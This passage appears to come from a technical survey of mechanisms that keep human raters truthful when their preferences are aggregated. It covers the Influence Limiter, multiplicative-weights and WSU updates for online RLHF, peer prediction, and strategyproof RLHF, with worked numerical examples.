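Shares reduce the effect of an outside interest but don't remove it. In the example, being honest about wind is worth only 0.024 more to the expert than recommending solar. An expert who stands to gain more than that from solar will recommend it, unless the company offers more shares or deducts the gain.

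### Data owners who want a good fit

People who supply training data may also care more about the result than about their reputation. Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe a 2010 paper by Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia on regression, in which each participant holds a private dataset and wants the learned function to fit it well. The participants want the learner to agree with them and aren't trying to predict an outcome accurately.

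The choice of loss then has almost the opposite effect. The absolute loss, which makes forecasters report 0 or 1, makes honesty optimal here. Suppose three people hold the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the learner fits a single number to their reports. Minimising the quadratic loss gives the average, 0.5, which the third person can raise to 0.6 by reporting 1. Minimising the absolute loss gives the median, also 0.5, which the third person can't change by exaggerating.

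This protection can fail when people hold more than one value. Suppose one person holds 1, 1 and 0, and another holds 0 and 0. The median of all five values is 0, which gives the first person a total absolute loss of 2. If the first person reports their 0 as a 1, the median moves to 1 and the loss on their true data falls to 1. Strategyproof reward learning faces a similar problem because each rater judges many responses.

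### Limiting influence to what a rater has earned

Compensation requires the learner to know what experts want. Another approach is to limit the damage anyone can do, whatever their motive. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami apply this to websites that recommend products or articles. Some people have a financial reason to distort the ratings, and may create many false accounts to do so. For example, a side market for high ratings developed around the news site Digg.

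Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, which they introduced in 2007, gives each rater a reputation that starts at a small value, c/n. Here n is the number of false accounts the site wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will accept from all of them together. For one item and one user who will later judge it, a simple version works like this:

1. A rater submits a rating, and the site calculates the prediction q that it would make if it trusted the rater fully.
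2. The site moves its current prediction only a fraction β of the way to q, where β is the rater's reputation or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. Once the user has judged the item, the rater's reputation rises by β times the amount by which q would have reduced the loss. If q would have increased the loss, the reputation falls in the same way.

Under a convex loss such as the quadratic, moving the prediction a fraction β of the way to q does at most β times the damage of moving it all the way. So a rater who gives a bad rating loses at least as much reputation as the damage the rating does. Reputation can't go below zero, because losses lie between 0 and 1 and β is never more than the reputation. Over any number of items, a rater can therefore make the predictions worse by at most c/n on balance, and an attacker with n accounts can make them worse by at most c.

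This rule penalizes lying far more heavily than WSU does. Suppose the current prediction is 0.5, which is the true probability, and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 reports 1. The rater loses a quarter of that reputation on average, while the expert with a share of 0.1 in the WSU example lost only about 1 per cent of that share. The penalty also doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows. Raters gain nothing by repeating the current prediction, since they earn reputation only by improving it.

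The drawback is that the site has to ignore much of what honest newcomers tell it. Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so a new rater starts with a reputation of 0.001. Suppose also that the user likes every item, and that the site would predict 0.5 without the rater and 0.9 with the rater at full influence. Each rating would then reduce the quadratic loss by 0.24, so the rater's reputation grows by 24 per cent each time. The rater needs 33 items to reach full influence, and over those items the site misses a total reduction in loss of up to 6.7. Guarding against a million accounts instead of a thousand raises these figures to 65 items and 14.4.

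The amount of information lost grows slowly because reputation grows exponentially. Resnick and Sami proved that the Influence Limiter discards information of order log(n/c) from each honest rater, and that any equally robust algorithm must discard as much in the worst case. Some loss is unavoidable because a lucky guesser can look like an expert. Among 1,000 accounts that rate at random on yes-or-no questions, about one will be right ten times in a row, so the site can't yet trust an honest rater with the same record. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false accounts.

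Regret combines the damage from dishonest reports with the loss from ignoring honest ones. Resnick and Sami treat the two separately and give priority to limiting damage, arguing that attackers have no reason to attack if they can't do much harm. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* extends this kind of protection to users who must decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user, and doesn't depend on how many users there are. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

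The Influence Limiter does not stop a rater from earning a reputation honestly and then misusing it. A rater who has reached full influence could push the prediction for their own product from 0.1 to 1. If the user dislikes the product, the quadratic loss rises by 0.99. The rater's earlier contributions have already offset this increase, so their net effect on the site's total loss is about zero. But the rater may have gained a lot if that product mattered more to them than all the items before it.

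Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate damage from a rating. A false rating may distort how the algorithm processes later ratings, and an attacker who knows how the algorithm works can exploit this. They leave protection against such attacks to future work.

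## Mechanisms that reweight raters in online RLHF

Hao and Duan weight people who rate a language model's responses, much as the Influence Limiter weights people who rate products for a website. Their December 2024 mechanism is multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss, so existing results about that algorithm apply to it. Their May 2026 paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extends the mechanism to cover unreliable verification, raters who join late, and rounds with only one rater.

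### One round of the loop

K raters judge m pairs of responses in each of T rounds:

1. The current model writes two responses to each of m prompts.
2. For each pair j, rater i reports a probability pᵢⱼ that the first response is better.
3. The developer averages the reports, weighted by the raters' shares, and uses the averages to train the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO).
4. Users try the new model, and their experience shows which response in each pair was better. The outcome yⱼ is 1 if it was the first and 0 otherwise.
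5. The developer updates every rater's raw weight, which starts at 1:

wᵢ ← wᵢ · [1 − η · (1/m) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − yⱼ)²]

Suppose one of five raters has a mean squared error of 0.1 and the other four each have 0.3. With a step size of 0.12, which suits 100 rounds, the best rater's share of the total weight rises from 20 to about 75 per cent over those rounds, which take nearly two years at one round a week.

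The DPO loss in step 3 expects a winner and a loser, and Hao and Duan don't explain how to use an average such as 0.6. One option is to count the pair in both orders, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Step 4 requires a verified answer, so the 2026 paper considers factual prompts, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can confirm later. Most developers don't have verified answers, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check.

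With η = (2/3)√(2 ln K / T), the mechanism's belief regret is at most 3√(T ln K / 2), or about 2.12√(T ln K). This is slightly looser than the bound of 2√(T ln K) that Arora and colleagues give for the same algorithm. The number of rounds matters more than the number of comparisons, because the losses in each round are averaged into one. For five raters and a year of weekly rounds, the bound is about 19, or 0.37 a round, while a developer who always predicted 0.5 would lose only 0.25 a round. Reducing the bound to 0.01 a round would take about 72,000 rounds.

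### Averaging, the median and majority agreement

Hao and Duan proved that uniform averaging and the median can both have regret proportional to T. Suppose one of five raters is always certain of the right answer and the other four are always certain of the wrong one. The average report is then wrong by 0.8, so its squared loss is 0.64 per round, compared with 1 for the median and 0 for the best rater.

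These are worst cases, and averaging often does well when raters make different mistakes, as it did in Freeman and colleagues' simulation.

The two papers also treat the median's incentives differently. In the 2024 model, a rater has weight only if their report is the median. If everyone else reports 0.3, a rater who believes 0.8 gets no weight unless they also report 0.3, so raters can settle on any common number. The 2026 paper cites older research in which the median is truthful because people want the result to be close to their own preference. However, its conclusion lists the median among the untruthful methods without giving a new proof.

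The 2026 paper replaces uniform averaging with a more sophisticated benchmark, expectation–maximisation (EM). EM infers the right answer from the raters' answers and gives more weight to raters who agree with it. Suppose EM starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70 per cent of the time, and four of them choose response a. With a uniform prior on reliability, the fifth rater gets an estimated reliability of 0.66 for choosing a and 0.36 for choosing the other response, regardless of which is better. A rater who disagrees with the majority can therefore gain weight by reporting the majority's choice instead.

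EM's regret can also grow linearly with T if most raters are wrong in the same way. But EM, the benchmark, does not use the verified outcomes that the new mechanism receives after every round, so comparing the two reflects the value of verification as well as the value of a truthful update.

### Hedge does better than the benchmark suggests

The 2026 paper proves that Hedge is not truthful for raters who want raw weight over many rounds, but it doesn't prove that Hedge has high regret. A new calculation shows that Hedge doesn't have high regret if raters choose their best reports.

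Under Hedge, raters gain less from exaggerating when the loss is averaged over m comparisons, because the effective step size for each comparison is η/m. If a rater considers the outcomes independent, their best report is within η/(4m) of their belief. With 50 raters, 20 comparisons a round and 500 rounds, η is about 0.083, so this bound is about 0.001.

In this example, Hedge's belief regret is at most 53, including the effect of exaggeration, while the published bound for the truthful mechanism is 94. The difference comes from a tighter proof for Hedge and doesn't mean Hedge would perform better, but it shows that a small departure from truthfulness need not cause much regret.

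### Which raters the truthfulness proof covers

Hao and Duan assume that a rater wants to maximise the expected total of their raw weights over all rounds. An honest report maximises the expected multiplier in each round, and a higher multiplier raises all later raw weights by the same factor. Honesty is therefore optimal however far ahead the rater looks, as long as they regard the rounds as independent.

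This result covers a rater who earns a fixed amount per unit of raw weight in every round. The 2026 paper extends it to any increasing function of the expected total, but not to a bonus that depends on each round's weight in a more complicated way. Both papers also give influence as a motive, but the proof doesn't cover a rater who wants influence. A rater's influence on the training labels is their share of the weight, and multiplicative weights is not exactly truthful for experts who want a larger share.

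The error is small, however. With five equally weighted raters, one comparison and η = 0.1, a rater who believes 0.5 while the others report 0 does best to report about 0.515, which raises their expected share in the next round by about four millionths.

Frongillo and colleagues' argument for Hedge can be adapted to give a general limit on how far a rater's best report is from the rater's belief. A rater's share is a concave function of each report, and the outcome of one comparison changes any raw weight by a factor of at most about 1 + η/m. The best report is therefore within about 3η/(4m) of the belief, even if the rater looks several rounds ahead. As with Hedge, this assumes that the rater regards outcomes as independent and other raters' reports as fixed. The table applies this new calculation to five raters and 10,000 rounds.

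| Update and raters' aim | Comparisons per round | Largest useful misreport | Bound on belief regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, raw weight | Any number | 0 | 269 |
| Multiplicative weights, share | 1 | 0.009 | 450 |
| Multiplicative weights, share | 20 | 0.0005 | 278 |
| WSU, share in the next round | Any number | 0 | 254 |

WSU would remove myopic raters' incentive to lie. It needs the same reports and outcomes as multiplicative weights and has a slightly lower regret bound. Honest reporting remains optimal even if a rater expects outcomes within a round to be correlated, because the loss from each comparison enters the rater's next share separately. Raters who want a share in later rounds could still gain by lying, though very little in the known examples. Developers should use WSU if their raters want influence, but keep multiplicative weights if they pay raters by raw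 weight.

### Late arrivals and unreliable verification

A newcomer who is more accurate than an established rater eventually overtakes them. If the newcomer's expected loss is lower by at least Δ in every round, the 2026 paper shows that this takes at most

ln(established rater's weight / newcomer's weight) / (ηΔ)

rounds, rounded up. The paper describes this as quick, but it may not be. With five raters and 500 rounds, η is about 0.054. A newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has a loss lower by 0.1 may need about 430 rounds.

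The result assumes that a newcomer starts with less weight than the current raters. But raw weights only fall, so a newcomer who started at 1, as everyone else did, would usually have more. In the same example, a rater with an average loss of 0.2 has a raw weight of about 0.34 after 100 rounds. That rater could nearly triple their weight by re-registering under another name. The developer therefore has to set a newcomer's weight relative to the current weights and check identities.

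Unreliable verification causes a larger problem. Suppose the recorded outcome is wrong with probability ε, at random. A rater then does best to predict the recorded outcome instead of the true one, and reports

p = (1 − 2ε) · b + ε

With an error rate of 10 per cent, a rater who believes 0.9 reports 0.82. The guarantee on average regret worsens by 2ε, here 0.2 per round, and this increase doesn't shrink as T grows.

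A developer who knows ε can remove the extra term. When y is 0 or 1, the quadratic loss equals p² + y(1 − 2p), which is linear in y. The developer can therefore replace y in this expression with (ỹ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ỹ is the recorded outcome. When ε is 0.1, this number is −0.125 or 1.125. It equals the true outcome on average, so the estimated loss is also right on average and honest reporting is optimal again. The correction doesn't work if the errors are systematic. If users consistently mistake confident answers for accurate ones, raters who make the same mistake will gain weight.

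### One rater per round

The 2026 paper also considers a developer who can hear only one rater in each round. The developer picks rater i with probability πᵢ and uses that rater's reports as the training labels. Each rater has an underlying weight g, which starts at 1, and only the selected rater's weight changes. If that rater's mean squared error is ℓ, the update is

g ← g · [1 − η · (ℓ/π) · (1 − η/π)]

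w = (1 − u) · g + u

where u is a small number that keeps every rater's chance of selection above zero.

The factor 1 − η/π is the same correction for noisy loss estimates that Zimmert and Marinov introduced in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, which the 2026 paper doesn't cite. If η is 0.01 and the rater was selected with probability π = 0.05, both methods multiply the estimated loss by 0.8.

The methods differ in how they explore. Zimmert and Marinov keep the shares adding up to 1 and mix in a uniform choice, so exploration takes up a fixed fraction of rounds. Hao and Duan add u to raw weights that keep shrinking. Once every g is much smaller than u, all raters have nearly the same weight, and the developer again chooses almost uniformly at random.

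A new calculation shows how much this matters with five raters, a million rounds and the recommended settings of η ≈ 0.0002 and u ≈ 0.002. The best rater loses 0.15 in every round, and each of the others loses 0.25. The best rater's chance of selection rises to about 61 per cent after 110,000 rounds, but falls back to about 20 per cent by round 300,000. From then on, the developer loses about 0.08 more per round than the best rater, so the total regret is at least 55,000, which exceeds the upper bound of about 15,000 given by the theorem in the 2026 paper.

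An error in the theorem's proof explains the conflict. One step bounds 1/K above by 2u/K, which is valid only if u is at least ½, but the proof assumes that u is at most ½. The proof therefore does not establish the claimed √T regret, and in this example the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. Mixing exploration into the selection probabilities, as Zimmert and Marinov do, would repair the proof.

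This version also makes an odd assumption about what raters want. A rater's raw weight can fall only when the developer selects them, so someone who cared only about raw weight would prefer never to be selected, while a rater who wants work or influence would want to be selected. The truthfulness proof covers only the next round, because a rater's later chances of selection depend on their earlier reports.

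### Experiments with synthetic raters

In the 2024 paper's experiment, Hao and Duan used a dataset of Reddit posts and a model that summarised them, but they generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random. With 100 raters and 50 comparisons a round, the mechanism's average regret fell towards zero, while the average regret from using the mean or median stayed above zero. They reported results for weights and regret, which don't show whether the summaries improved.

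The simulation in the 2026 paper had five raters with errors of 0–0.1, 0.45–0.55, 0.55–0.65, 0.65–0.75 and 0.75–0.85, so three of the five always favoured the wrong answer. With 20 comparisons a round, the mechanism gave the best rater more than 90 per cent of the weight within 500 rounds. The version with one rater per round selected the best rater with nearly 80 per cent probability after 2,500 rounds. It avoided the drift back to uniform selection because the best rater was almost perfect, with an average squared error of about 0.003.

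This design makes averaging and the median look especially bad. The average report is off by about 0.53, for a loss of 0.28 per round, and the median is off by about 0.6, for a loss of 0.36. A developer who ignored the raters and always predicted 0.5 would lose 0.25 per round.

A further simulation with 50 raters compared the mechanism with EM, Hedge and the median. The 2026 paper reports that only the mechanism's average regret fell as T grew. The simulation used the same step size for Hedge and the mechanism, with 20 comparisons a round, so a rater's best report under Hedge would exaggerate only very slightly. If raters had chosen their best reports, Hedge's average belief regret should also have fallen. The simulated raters must have misreported much more than would benefit them under Hedge, but the paper doesn't state how it generated their reports.

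### GPT-2 and radio channels

The only experiment that measured a trained model's answers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to decide whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The raters' beliefs came from radio measurements in a dataset of about 500,000 transmissions over four channels, not from people.

Training lasted 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training and 5,000 test examples. In each round, the researchers used one of several methods to combine the raters' reports, then trained GPT-2 on the result with DPO. Training changed about 0.3 million of the 124 million parameters in the main version of the model.

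One of the comparison methods was a voting algorithm from *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025), designed to combine the answers of several language models. It estimates how often each model is right, with a margin for uncertainty, and then searches for the voting weights that make the group most likely to be right. Its regret compared with the best weighted group is of order √(KT ln T). That group is often a harder standard than the best individual model, since three independent models that are each right 70 per cent of the time reach 78 per cent by majority vote. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, nine models reached 92.7 per cent accuracy. The algorithm assumes that the models don't answer strategically.

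The 2026 paper reports that its mechanism had the highest win rate, with the median second. The voting algorithm and a Bayesian method did about as well as EM and Hedge. The mechanism also beat the median with 15 and 25 raters, with four sizes of GPT-2, and in the version with one rater per round. The paper presents the win rates only as graphs.

The win rate is the fraction of test questions that the trained model answers correctly and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. It ignores questions that the original got right and the trained model gets wrong. If the original model is right 60 per cent of the time, a model that always gives the opposite answer has the highest possible win rate, 40 per cent, even though its accuracy has fallen to 40 per cent. Overall accuracy would have been a better measure.

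The results also provide little evidence about incentives. With five raters and 20 rounds, the mechanism's step size is about 0.27. A rater with a mean squared error of 0.3 keeps 92.0 per cent of their raw weight each round, compared with 92.3 per cent under Hedge with the same step size. Each round contains 20,000 examples, so a rater who regarded the examples as independent would exaggerate a report by only a few millionths under Hedge. A large difference between the two methods must therefore come mainly from how the researchers simulated misreporting, which the paper again does not describe.

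### Raters who want to change the model

The 2024 paper opens with raters who misreport to pull a model towards their own preferences, for example by giving a score of 0 or 10 to move an average as far as possible. But the mechanism's proof covers only how much weight a rater has, not how the rater uses it.

With large batches, a rater loses little weight by lying to influence selected labels. If a rater misreports one comparison out of m, their average loss changes by only 1/m as much as it would if that were the only comparison, but the effect on the label is the same. Suppose a rater with a fifth of the weight believes 0.5 on 200 comparisons about one topic and reports 1 on all of them. Each of those labels moves by 0.1. In the GPT-2 experiment, with 20,000 comparisons a round, the rater would lose only about 0.0001 of their share. The averaging that makes it pointless to lie to gain weight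 therefore also makes it easy to influence selected labels, and WSU has the same problem.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about the final model. They use a single batch of data and seek the model that raters value most on average, so there is no correct answer to reward raters for. They show that one strategic rater can ruin an existing method's result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

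In this setting, an exactly truthful method, which gives no rater any reason to lie, achieves at most 1/K of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof uses a result from voting theory that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. If it follows one rater and all the others want something else, the outcome is bad for nearly all raters.

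Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept approximate truthfulness. They estimate each rater's reward function separately, take the median of each parameter across raters, and choose a model that does well even under unfavourable estimates. With n comparisons per rater, a rater's gain from lying shrinks roughly like 1/√n if the comparisons cover the possible responses well and the model can adjust each feature independently.

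Payments are another option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who repeatedly asks people to choose between two allocations of a resource and estimates each person's costs from their choices. The planner then uses Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which depend on how a person's participation affects everyone else's costs. These payments make each person want the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost. As in the truthful advertising auctions, the planner separates exploration from exploitation, and regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Lying stops being profitable only in the long run. The method was tested on simulated electricity demand, not on language models.

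It is less clear how often raters behave strategically in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. As evidence of misreporting, it cites studies of the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers falsely claimed certain demographic traits, experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. Lying about oneself to get work is different from distorting one's judgements to be given more weight or to change a model.

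## When no outcome shows which rater was right

Hao and Duan's mechanisms score raters against verified outcomes, which most preference data lack. Using the theory of expert advice to weight raters depends on four premises:

1. Someone later observes which response was better.
2. That outcome is the same for every rater.
3. The raters' reports do not affect it.
4. The most accurate single rater is a sensible standard for the developer to aim at.

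Whether they hold depends on what the raters are judging. Raters might compare two programs, which the developer can test, or two summaries of an article, which later users will rate. They might also compare two answers about whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die.

| Premise | Program | Summary | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes an outcome | Yes, once the tests run | Only for the summaries that users see | No |
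| It is the same for every rater | Yes | Only if raters predict what users will like | No |
| Reports do not affect it | Yes, if the tests are independent | Not usually | There is no outcome to affect |
| The best rater is a sensible standard | Usually | If users want similar things | Only once someone has chosen a standard |

### Testing the premises

All four premises can hold for programs. But if the tests are quick and cheap, the developer can train on their results and doesn't need raters. Raters are more useful when checking is slow, for example when a fault appears only after months of use. But the outcome may then come too late to motivate them, as *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) points out. The tests also can't show which of two correct programs is easier to read.

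Users disagree about summaries, because a specialist may want details that bore a casual reader. The developer can still create a common outcome by asking raters for the probability that a randomly chosen user will prefer summary a, and scoring their answers against one such user's choice. If 60 per cent of users prefer summary a, the best report under the quadratic loss is 0.6, whatever the rater's own taste.

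Keeping the outcome independent of the reports is harder. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer short summaries and 40 prefer long ones, but the raters favour long ones and the developer trains the model accordingly. If half of the users who prefer short summaries stop using the model, 30 of them remain, along with the 40 who prefer long ones. Now 57 per cent of the remaining users prefer long summaries, and the raters appear to have been right. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto an applicant, so that the member's negative rating always matches the outcome. The developer could avoid this problem by showing both summaries to a random sample of people, whether or not they use the model.

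No later event will show who was right about assisted dying, and some raters may not have a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially when a question concerns values. In the two RLHF datasets it examined, inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions. The choice of which raters to count can therefore decide the result, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

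### Whose standard does the best rater meet?

A developer can always create an outcome for a moral question by treating the verdict of a majority or a reference panel as correct. The regret guarantee still holds, but it covers only agreement with that verdict.

Suppose three of five raters always report 1 on a group of related moral questions, and the other two always report 0. The developer runs WSU for 10,000 rounds with the recommended step size of about 0.013. If the outcome is the majority's verdict, the two dissenters have less than 1 per cent of the weight after 500 rounds, and the learner's total regret is about 40. If the outcome comes from a panel that agrees with the dissenters, the other three lose their weight just as completely, and the regret is about 72. Both figures are far below the bound of 254, so the regret guarantee holds in both cases, even though the resulting models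 give opposite answers to these questions.

Raters who want weight also have a reason to guess what the panel will decide. Suppose a rater thinks response a has only a 0.1 probability of being the better answer, but a 0.9 probability of being the one the panel prefers. A report of 0.1 has an expected quadratic loss of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for a report of 0.9. The loss is still proper, but it rewards raters for honestly predicting the panel's verdict rather than for reporting their own moral judgement. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem from Canice Prendergast's work on "Yes Men", employees who tell the boss what they think the boss believes. If an employee has both their own information and a hint about the boss's opinion, no scoring rule based on the boss's opinion can separate the employee's information from the hint.

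Whether guessing is a problem depends on why the developer consults raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Guessing what the designers would say is then the job. OpenAI's InstructGPT project took this approach, and used 75 per cent agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.
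- **Evidence:** raters provide information about a fact, or about what a community believes. Weighting them by accuracy makes sense for facts. For a community's beliefs, the raters should usually be a representative sample, and their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.
- **Authority:** raters help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne argues that checking them against the designers' answers, or against each other, is then out of place.

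In the example with five raters, WSU turns a 60–40 split into near unanimity. That would mislead a developer who wanted to know how opinion was divided, and it would disenfranchise the minority if the raters were supposed to have authority. Coyne recommends separating the aspects of a response and treating each according to its purpose. A developer could weight raters by accuracy when they check an answer's medical facts, but give a representative group equal votes on its moral stance.

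### Peer prediction

When there is no outcome to check, a developer can score raters against one another. The obvious method is to reward agreement, but this discourages raters from reporting anything unusual. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. If the product is good, 85 per cent of raters have a good experience with it, and if it is poor, 45 per cent do. A rater who has a bad experience should still expect another rater to have a good one with probability 0.54, so a rater rewarded for agreement does best to report a good experience.

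Peer prediction uses each rater's report to forecast another rater's report. If a rater reports a bad experience, the system forecasts a 0.54 chance that a second rater, called the reference rater, will report a good one. After a good report, the forecast is 0.71. The system then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a rater who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 from reporting it and −0.76 from claiming a good one, as long as the reference rater is honest. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

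There are also uninformative equilibria, in which reports have nothing to do with experience. If everyone always reports a good experience, each rater scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while a rater who switched to a bad report would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. Everyone also does better than under honest reporting, where the average score is −0.63. With at least three raters, the system can remove this advantage by making each rater pay for another rater's score, so that the payments add up to zero. But always reporting a good experience is still an equilibrium, and raters can do it without trying the product.

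The system also needs estimates of how likely each experience is, and raters have to accept those estimates. Miller and colleagues suggest deriving them from past ratings and allowing for known differences in taste. A rater with private information about other raters may still gain by misreporting.

Peer prediction scores can't simply replace the losses in WSU. In a new calculation for the product example, five raters have equal shares, the loss is quadratic, and one rater has a good experience. If this rater falsely reports a bad one, their own expected loss rises by 0.03, but the expected loss of the peer scored against their report rises by 0.32. WSU gives the rater part of the share that peer loses, so the rater gains by lying. To prevent this, a developer could divide the raters into two groups, each with a fixed total weight, and always score raters against someone in the other group.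 Honesty would then be an equilibrium for myopic raters.

Later methods try to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium, or reduce the attraction of the consensus in other ways. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. People who think they hold a minority view can therefore still expect to do best by stating it. Most of these methods assume that people want the highest expected score, but a rater who has to pass some threshold to keep a job may prefer to gamble. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) gives a mechanism for yes-or-no reports that makes honesty optimal for a wide range of such motives.

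*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. An answer that every model always gives scores zero, because it was predictable anyway. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even though the model calculating the scores had only 135 million parameters. But the questions had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for moral disagreements.

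### Eliciting comparisons without an outcome

Many peer prediction methods require raters to judge tasks that look alike in advance. Comparisons don't fit this requirement, because preferring a to b and b to c makes it more likely that someone prefers a to c. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use this connection to pay raters. Suppose rater 1 compares responses a and b. Two other raters each compare one of these with a third response, c:

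- Rater 2 says whether c is better than b.
- Rater 3 says whether c is better than a.

If rater 1 prefers a to b, then c is more likely to beat b than to beat a. Write s = 1 if a rater prefers the response named first (a for rater 1, c for the others) and s = −1 otherwise. Rater 1's payment is

s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

This rewards rater 1 for agreeing with rater 2 and penalises agreement with rater 3.

For example, suppose all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely. Raters identify the better of two responses 70 per cent of the time if the two are next to each other in the ranking, and 90 per cent if they are the best and the worst. If rater 1 prefers a, the probability that rater 2 prefers c is 0.58, and the probability that rater 3 does is 0.42. Rater 1 can expect to earn 0.32 by reporting honestly and to lose 0.32 by lying.

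If everyone always names the first response, or answers at random, the expected payment is zero. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think, which pays the same. The goal changes from low regret to an honest equilibrium that raters have no reason to abandon together.

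The proof assumes that every rater has the same probability of preferring one response to another. It also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if a tends to beat b and b tends to beat c, then a beats c even more often. These assumptions are reasonable when raters judge the quality of a summary, but Chen and colleagues warn that they may fail when opinions are polarised. Suppose 30 per cent of raters in the example rank responses in the opposite order from everyone else. If the other raters are honest, a minority rater expects to lose 0.13 by being honest and gain 0.13 by lying. If the whole minority lies, the developer sees a single shared ranking and each minority rater expects to earn 0.32.

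Chen and colleagues tested the payments on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 per cent would have earned a positive amount by reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The main test used women of similar age and regional background to avoid large differences in taste, though the method also worked in less similar groups. The researchers calculated the payments from existing rankings, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the payments.

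### Raters who want the model to share their preferences

Paying raters for accuracy may not keep them honest if they care about the final model, just as a proper loss may not keep an expert honest if the expert has a stake in the decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, one who values only detail and one who values only warmth. Response a provides 0.5 of each, while response b provides 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The developer should choose a, which has a total value of 1 compared with 0.75 for b. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the reported total for a falls to 0.5 while the total for b stays at 0.75, so the developer chooses b.

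The goal here is to maximize the average value to the raters rather than to minimize regret. An example helps show why, with K raters, exactly strategyproof methods without payments can't guarantee more than 1/K of the best average. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each. A method that always follows one particular rater is strategyproof, but its average value is only about 0.2, compared with nearly 1 for the shared second choice, and more data would not close the gap.

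The pessimistic-median method avoids this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature, such as detail or warmth, independently. It then gives the model as much of a feature as possible if the raters' median value for it is positive, and as little as possible if the median is negative. A rater can't move the median across zero in their favour by exaggerating, so honesty would be exactly optimal if the developer knew the reported values precisely. With K raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the shortfall in average value by terms of order √(d/K) and K√(d/n). The second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first holds only if the median approaches the average as more raters join, which need not happen. If 60 per cent of raters value a feature at −0.1 and the rest value it at 0.9, the average is 0.3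 but the median is −0.1, so the method would minimise a feature that it should maximise, however many raters there were.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of VCG payments to minimise the total distance between the raters' true opinions and the combined one. Each rater pays for the extra distance that their report imposes on the others, which makes honesty optimal whatever the others report. Suppose one rater believes 0.6, two others report 0.2, and the developer takes the average. If distance means squared difference and each unit costs a rater $100, an honest report leads to an average of 0.33. The first rater then loses $7.11 from disagreement and pays $3.56, for a total of $10.67. Reporting 1 would reduce the loss from disagreement to $1.78 but raise the payment to $14.22, for a total of $16.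 Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect such payments through taxes, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays each rater. Either would have to know how much money a given amount of disagreement is worth to each rater, and the calculation leaves out users whose views no rater shares.
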